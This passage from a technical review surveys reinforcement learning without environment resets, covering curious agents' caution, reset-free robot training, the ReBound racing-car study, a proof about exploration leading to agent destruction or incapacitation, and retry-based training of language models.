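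Reading code cannot show how much any of these conventions changes an agent's behaviour. The thresholds in this section come from made-up numbers, and an agent may never learn its values accurately enough for the thresholds to affect what it does. A program's defaults also don't prove which settings produced the published results. In the code for *Dynamic Bottleneck*, a comment gives lambda as 0.99, but the default is 0.95. An action ten steps before a death would receive 82% of the error with lambda at 0.99 and 54% with lambda at 0.95.

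The "use_news" setting would make a direct test easy, because an experimenter could compare two groups of curiosity-only runs that differ only in that option. The program already records the length of each episode, but the experimenter would have to add a record of the dangerous jumps that the agents avoided.

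## Learning where nothing resets the world

In the game experiments, the program returned the game to its start after a game over, whatever end-of-episode flag the learning algorithm received. Outside a simulator, a person or a purpose-built machine has to do the resetting. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to close a door, where somebody has to open the door again before each attempt. Without such resets, an error doesn't lead to a dull restart, so the usual explanation of a curious agent's caution no longer applies as it stands.

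Whether the caution survives depends on the situation:

- An agent trains with resets, and its finished policy then acts without them.
- An agent learns from scratch in one continuing life.
- An error leaves the agent able to act but unable to get back to where it was.

None of the studies below trained the same curious game agent with and without resets and compared the risks it took. The study of forgetting in curious agents came closest. It compared training with and without resets, but it measured prediction error at the starting point instead of risk. The rest of the evidence comes from robots, simulated cars, grid worlds and a proof, and most of the agents studied earn reward for a task.

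### What the boring restart predicts

By the earlier arithmetic, a policy that moves from a world with resets to one without them should take too many risks.

The explanation predicts that an agent learning in one continuing life will be cautious only where errors take time to undo. If the frontier agent slips down a slope and needs 100 unrewarded steps to climb back, it loses as much as it would from a reset to a point 100 steps away, so it should be just as careful. The layout of the world, rather than the programmer's reset, now determines how long the walk back is.

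Unlike a dead agent, a stuck one goes on collecting curiosity reward, at least for a while. Suppose an agent falls into a new pit it can't leave and earns 1/√n on its nth step there. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward from the pit is 16.4 on arrival and about 1 after ten thousand steps. An agent that knew this would accept a risk of up to 0.37 at the frontier, close to the 0.33 of an agent whose return stops at death. But an agent has no data on pits until it gets stuck, and if it is stuck for good, it can't use what it learns. Without resets, it has to recognise the danger from some milder accident.

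### One continuing life

Sharma and colleagues describe how often resets happen with ε, the probability that a reset interrupts the agent at any step. Ordinary training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, so ε is between 0.001 and 0.01. A robot that someone attends to every few hours or days would have an ε of about one in 100,000 to one in a million.

Sharma and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on a simulated cheetah that runs and a simulated fish that swims to a target, with 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets. Both did much worse as resets became rare. The cheetah's decline is surprising, because it can run forever on an endless plane and never needs a reset. They blame bootstrapping, since each value estimate depends on the next one in a chain many thousands of steps long. They restored the cheetah's performance by setting the target to the reward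 r alone at every thousandth step, as though the episode had ended there. Pardo and colleagues treat this as a mistake and correct it by bootstrapping at time-outs, but the cheetah ran well anyway.

The fish did not recover. It has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again, and nothing in its reward encourages it to leave. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, found the same problem in a task where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup and earns 1 for every step the ball stays there. Without resets, the agent kept the ball in the cup, so it never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. The agent could not fail permanently in this task, because it could always tip the ball out.

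Agents also get stuck in places without rewards. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared agents in a small world of resources, where one task was to make a salad. Agents trained with resets at least every 200 steps solved 12% of the test tasks, while agents trained in one long life solved none. The agents without resets often ended up in corners of the map or in areas without resources. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the setting and does not report any effect on risk-taking.

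A curious agent should escape some traps, such as a ball in a cup or an empty corner, because they lose their novelty. This also makes a novelty reward a useful replacement for the reset.

### Novelty in place of resets

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-fingered robotic hand to turn a valve, slide beads along a row and move a loose object to a given position. In a simulated version of the last task, an agent that received the object's exact position needed about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without them to do well during training. The agent trained without resets did badly in tests that started the object away from the goal. It had kept the object near the goal for most of its training and had rarely seen it further away.

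Zhu and colleagues therefore alternated two policies, each for a fixed number of steps. One was trained to reach the goal. The other received only the random network distillation reward, so it pushed the object into unfamiliar positions, from which the goal policy then had to recover. In simulation, with ten random seeds per method, only the full system solved all three tasks. On the real hand, it learned the bead task in about 5 hours and the valve task in about 17, without anyone resetting the objects.

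They also tried a policy that returned the object to chosen positions instead of novel ones. It solved the easier tasks, but its success with the loose object varied widely with the positions they chose. Their explanation is that an agent without resets needs a wider range of starting situations than a policy that always restores the same one can supply.

Sharma and colleagues later tested this novelty method, called R3L, on six simulated tasks. The agents had a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, about a thousandth as often as a reference agent. The table gives the average return of the final policy over five random seeds. In the first three tasks, 1 is the best possible score.

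| Task | Frequent resets | Rare resets, ordinary algorithm | Rare resets, novelty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a marked spot | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Close a door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Insert a peg | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1,204 | −2,705 | −2,639 |
| Pick up a light bulb | 2,029 | −239 | 729 |
| Walk to targets in a pen | −42 | −1,041 | −186 |

Seeking novelty helped in four tasks but not in the peg or kitchen tasks. Sharma and colleagues compared where agents spent their time with and without frequent resets, using a method that alternates between doing the task and undoing it. When resets were rare, the gripper drifted into the corners of the table, the peg stuck near the box that holds the hole, and the walking robot wandered away from its targets. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported a method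 that substantially narrowed the gap to episodic training on the door task.

None of these results measures caution. The beads and the valve in Zhu and colleagues' experiments stay within the hand's reach whatever it does, so a novelty policy can disturb them freely. The same policy would be rewarded for pushing a glass off the edge of a table, because the broken glass would be a new state.

### Refusing steps that the agent cannot undo

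An agent can be careful about getting stuck even if its own reward does not depend on it. Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies side by side. The forward policy earns the task's reward, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the world to its starting condition, for example with a walking robot upright near the place where it began. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks the action against the reset policy's estimate:

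allow action a in state s only if Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

Q_reset(s, a) is the expected return if the reset policy takes over after action a in state s. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this is roughly the probability of getting back. With a threshold of 0.4, the program blocks any action that leaves less than an estimated 40% chance of getting back, and the reset policy takes control early. A person steps in to perform what Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

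In one grid world, two goals give the same reward, so the forward policy has no reason to prefer either, but the agent can't leave one of them. The check repeatedly stopped the agent next to the inescapable goal, so the caution came from the check and not from the forward policy's values. In another grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task.

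Eysenbach and colleagues then used simulated robots that can get stuck without the episode ending. An arm can push a puck out of reach, and a running cheetah can jump off a cliff and stay stuck at the bottom until it is reset. On the puck task, the agent eventually matched one that was hard-reset after every episode, using half as many hard resets. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many hard resets as its always-reset counterpart and earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff. Allowing the reset policy four attempts instead of one cut hard resets on the puck task by another factor of 2.5, while the reward fell by less than a quarter.

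The check would also work with a curiosity reward in the forward policy, but the two would conflict, because the reset policy has the least experience in novel states and its estimates there are the least reliable. Eysenbach and colleagues use a group of value networks, usually 20, and in most experiments block an action if any of them predicts a poor chance of return. In the grid world, this pessimistic rule stopped the agent from exploring when the threshold was high. The agent explored efficiently only under the optimistic rule, which blocks an action when every network predicts a poor chance. On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference.

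Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Their method also counts all hard resets as equally bad, so it treats a broken wine glass the same as a block out of reach. Physical robots still need a few resets. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) describes a robot that alternated between doing and undoing a task every 20 steps. It also had a manual reset every 400 steps, because it could not otherwise recover from certain states.

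### Crashes that a car recovers from

The calculation of what an agent gains or loses by dying applies directly to a racing car that can back away from a wall and drive on. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car on tracks with slippery floors. A learned forward policy drives until a collision. A fixed controller then takes over until the car has stayed clear of the walls for 30 steps, and the forward policy resumes from there. In simulation, recovery took 38 steps on average, or about two seconds.

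The reward at each step is the car's speed, divided by 10 metres per second, minus a penalty at a collision of ten times the speed just before it. Reset-free methods usually also treat the collision as a termination, so the target is r alone. Honda and colleagues point out that this throws away everything the car earns after it recovers, and they call the loss a hidden collision penalty, because it acts like a penalty that the designer never wrote into the reward. If a crash is τc steps away, counting the crash itself, and recovery takes τres steps, the expected loss is

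γ^(τc + τres) × V(state after recovery).

The hidden penalty is larger when the car recovers faster, because a quick recovery leaves more reward for the algorithm to ignore.

*ReBound* treats the crash and the recovery as one long step. If the forward policy next acts L steps after the action that caused the crash, the target becomes

r + γ^L × V(state after recovery).

The agent earns no reward while it recovers, so a crash lowers its return through both the penalty written into the reward function and the time lost. The return is calculated as in the non-episodic case of the frontier example, with the length of the recovery in place of the walk back. Another option is to treat the crash as a time-out and discount the value of the recovered state by a single γ, however long the recovery took.

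The three treatments give very different targets for the same crash. Suppose a car has an expected return of 26 from driving on, hits the wall at 2 metres per second, takes 38 steps to recover, and then has an expected return of 26 again. Ignoring any speed after impact, the reward r is −2.

| Treatment of the crash | Target | Loss compared with driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | −2 | 28 |
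| Time-out | −2 + 0.99 × 26 = 23.7 | 2.3 |
| *ReBound* | −2 + 0.99³⁹ × 26 = 15.6 | 10.4 |

On these figures, the agent that treats a crash as a termination should drive most carefully, and the one that treats it as a time-out most recklessly. Honda and colleagues trained all three agents in simulation on a copy of their laboratory track and on scaled-down versions of two racing circuits, with five random seeds each. They then tested the forward policy alone, ten times per seed. Each test run ended after 500 steps (25 seconds) or at the first collision. The table shows the average return and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a collision.

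| Track | Termination | Time-out | *ReBound* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory track | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| Moscow Raceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

The time-out agent behaved as the arithmetic predicts, and Honda and colleagues give the same explanation, that it lost almost nothing in a crash beyond the written penalty. Contrary to the arithmetic, the termination agent crashed far more often than the *ReBound* agent, even though it had the most to lose from a crash.

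To find out why, Honda and colleagues compared the two agents' value estimates on the same 3,456 simulated drives. With termination, the correct value falls to almost zero just before a crash. The agent's network learned a gradual decline instead of this sudden drop, so its estimates were worst near a crash, where accuracy matters for a fast car. With *ReBound*, the correct value dips by only about a third, and the network's estimates matched it more closely. A large loss of value at death may therefore fail to make an agent cautious if it cannot learn where the danger begins.

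The *ReBound* network also made errors. Honda and colleagues changed the length of the recovery in the recorded drives and retrained small networks. The estimates included 0.80 of the later value for a recovery of 30 steps and 0.31 for one of 640 steps, while the correct shares are about 0.74 and 0.002. A network like this would badly underestimate how bad a crash is when it takes half a minute to recover from.

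The full method also subtracts the average reward, as Naik and colleagues do, with an adjustment for the length of the recovery. Without this centring, the agent trained with the *ReBound* target crashed less often than the termination agent on the laboratory track (50% of runs) but more often on Moscow Raceway (97%) and Oschersleben (93%). This agent loses less by crashing, which could explain the higher rates, but its training was also unstable. The time-out agent's crashes may have the same two causes.

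Centring made the termination agent crash less on all three tracks and settle into slow driving, at 0.59 metres per second on the laboratory track. This was unexpected, because the agent's endings are worth zero, so subtracting a positive average reward should make it crash more. Frequent crash penalties may have made the estimated average negative early in training, so that subtracting it added a bonus to every step, but Honda and colleagues do not report the estimate.

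They also trained a real car on the laboratory track, once with each method. With the recovery controller switched on, the *ReBound* car averaged 2.00 metres per second and a return of 68.3, compared with 1.36 metres per second and 3.9 for the termination car. When runs ended at the first collision, the *ReBound* car's return was 73.3 and the termination car's was 2.2. One training run per method is weak evidence, and the *ReBound* returns varied widely from run to run (standard deviations of 56 and 61). The target also helps less with other algorithms. With soft actor-critic, it raised the average return on two simulated tracks but lowered it on Oschersleben, from 256.5 to 186.8.

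### From a world that forgives to one that does not

The simulated tests of the racing car also test transfer, because the car trained where it could always recover from a crash, while each test ended at the first crash. By the arithmetic, the *ReBound* agent should have taken too many risks for the test, and the termination agent should have been suited to it. But the *ReBound* agent crashed less because it drove better. It could still have taken too many risks, since a crash rate depends on both skill and caution, and an equally skilled agent that was more averse to crashes might have done better still. The *ReBound* agent still crashed in about a third of its 25-second runs on the two circuits. Honda and colleagues leave crashes that the car cannot recover from to future work.

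A policy trained with resets may also lack the skill to correct its own mistakes. Sharma and colleagues started policies for the mug task from positions all over the table instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two policies trained with rare resets lost 2% and 14.3%. An agent that makes a mistake in a world without resets ends up in a similarly unusual position. The mistake then harms its performance more than it would harm a practised agent's, even if the mistake is reversible in principle.

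### A proof that thorough exploration ends badly

Long training can't solve the problem for an agent that insists on eventually doing as well as possible everywhere. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents that act in one endless life. By curiosity they mean exploration in general, not a particular reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they scale values so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1. The proof makes these assumptions:

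- A computer could calculate the environment's probabilities to any accuracy. The environment may be arbitrarily complicated, and it never restarts.
- In the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every computable environment, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero.

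The phrase "from its current position" makes the last requirement weaker than it sounds. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it because it has no better option there.

According to the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it never has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself.

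Suppose an agent has pulled a lever five times and gained nothing. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen and gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth pull. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it never sees evidence against that environment. If that environment were the real one, the agent's value would stay below 1, by the No Heaven assumption, while pulling the lever would have a value of 1. The gap would never close, so the agent would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh.

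The argument applies to any computable plan in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, so the agent tries every such plan infinitely often. If one of these plans has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent on each try, the agent's chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

In the frontier example, the agent refuses a jump when it would lose too much by dying. The lever argument does not allow such a refusal. However much the agent would lose, one more try is worthwhile in some possible environment, and the agent's guarantee covers that environment too.

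Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose value approaches the best only on average over time. The result covers situations that recur with a frequency above zero. Three known agents with guarantees of these kinds (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

The theorem does not cover an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, and action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts out believing there is an even chance that the change never comes, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing action 0. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns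 to the change ever coming drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying action 1. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although the agent may miss a better reward forever.

The theorem also does not apply to worlds where the agent can undo every mistake, because nothing there can destroy it. It does not establish when the accident will happen, and it does not cover the curious game agents in earlier experiments. Those agents train for a limited time, restart after every game over and are not guaranteed to play optimally in every computable environment. As their rewards fade, they may stop exploring long before they have tried everything.

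Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. They prove that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell could hold a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than the three thorough explorers, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It handed over control in about 7% of steps. The proof does not guarantee safety, because Mentee could still fall into a trap while pursuing reward on its own.

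An agent could also avoid death without resets or a mentor if it knew that death would remove its choices. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the variety of its own actions, measured by their entropy, and has four actions to choose from while alive. Acting at random earns ln 4, or 1.39, per step, for a discounted total of 139 at γ = 0.99. A dead agent has one option and earns ln 1 = 0 forever, so dying loses the full 139, and this loss doesn't shrink as the world becomes familiar. But the agent would be indifferent to falling into a pit where it could still choose among four useless movements. To avoid getting stuck, it would also need a reward for the variety of places it can reach.

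### More attempts for language models

If removing resets makes mistakes more harmful, allowing extra attempts should make them less harmful and might encourage bolder exploration. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, allowing a second attempt after a failure. A program checks each answer, and if the answer is wrong, the model sees it again with an instruction to try something else. The usual method, GRPO, has the model write a group of independent answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

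*ReAPO* aims to minimise the expected number of failed attempts before a correct one. Suppose a model solves a problem on the first attempt with probability 0.3 and on every later attempt with probability 0.5. If the first attempt fails, the model fails twice on average, including that attempt, so the expected number of failures is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Raising the first probability by 0.1 reduces this number by 0.2. If later attempts always succeeded, the same improvement would reduce it by only 0.1. Better retries make a failed first attempt matter less, just as faster recovery makes a crash matter less.

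The algorithm as Dao and colleagues run it leaves this effect out, because they assume that the expected cost of a failure is the same at every attempt and that a failed answer affects later ones only through the fact that it failed. A bold first attempt that reveals something useful then gets no more credit than a careless one. They call this assumption overly conservative but adopt it because it leads to a simple rule that credits each attempt only for its own result.

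During training, the share of second answers that repeated the failed first answer quickly fell to nearly zero. First attempts did not become more varied. On a set of competition problems, wrong first answers to the same question duplicated one another about as often under *ReAPO* as under GRPO. But averaged over seven benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved more problems on the first attempt after *ReAPO* (31.0%) than after GRPO (28.8%).

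Dao and colleagues also tested a version that gave every attempt in a sequence the same credit, so a first failure was not penalized if the retry succeeded. Models trained this way solved fewer problems on the first attempt than those trained with *ReAPO*. The variety of a model's answers is only a rough guide to how much risk it takes, since a model can try the same unlikely method every time or give many different safe answers.
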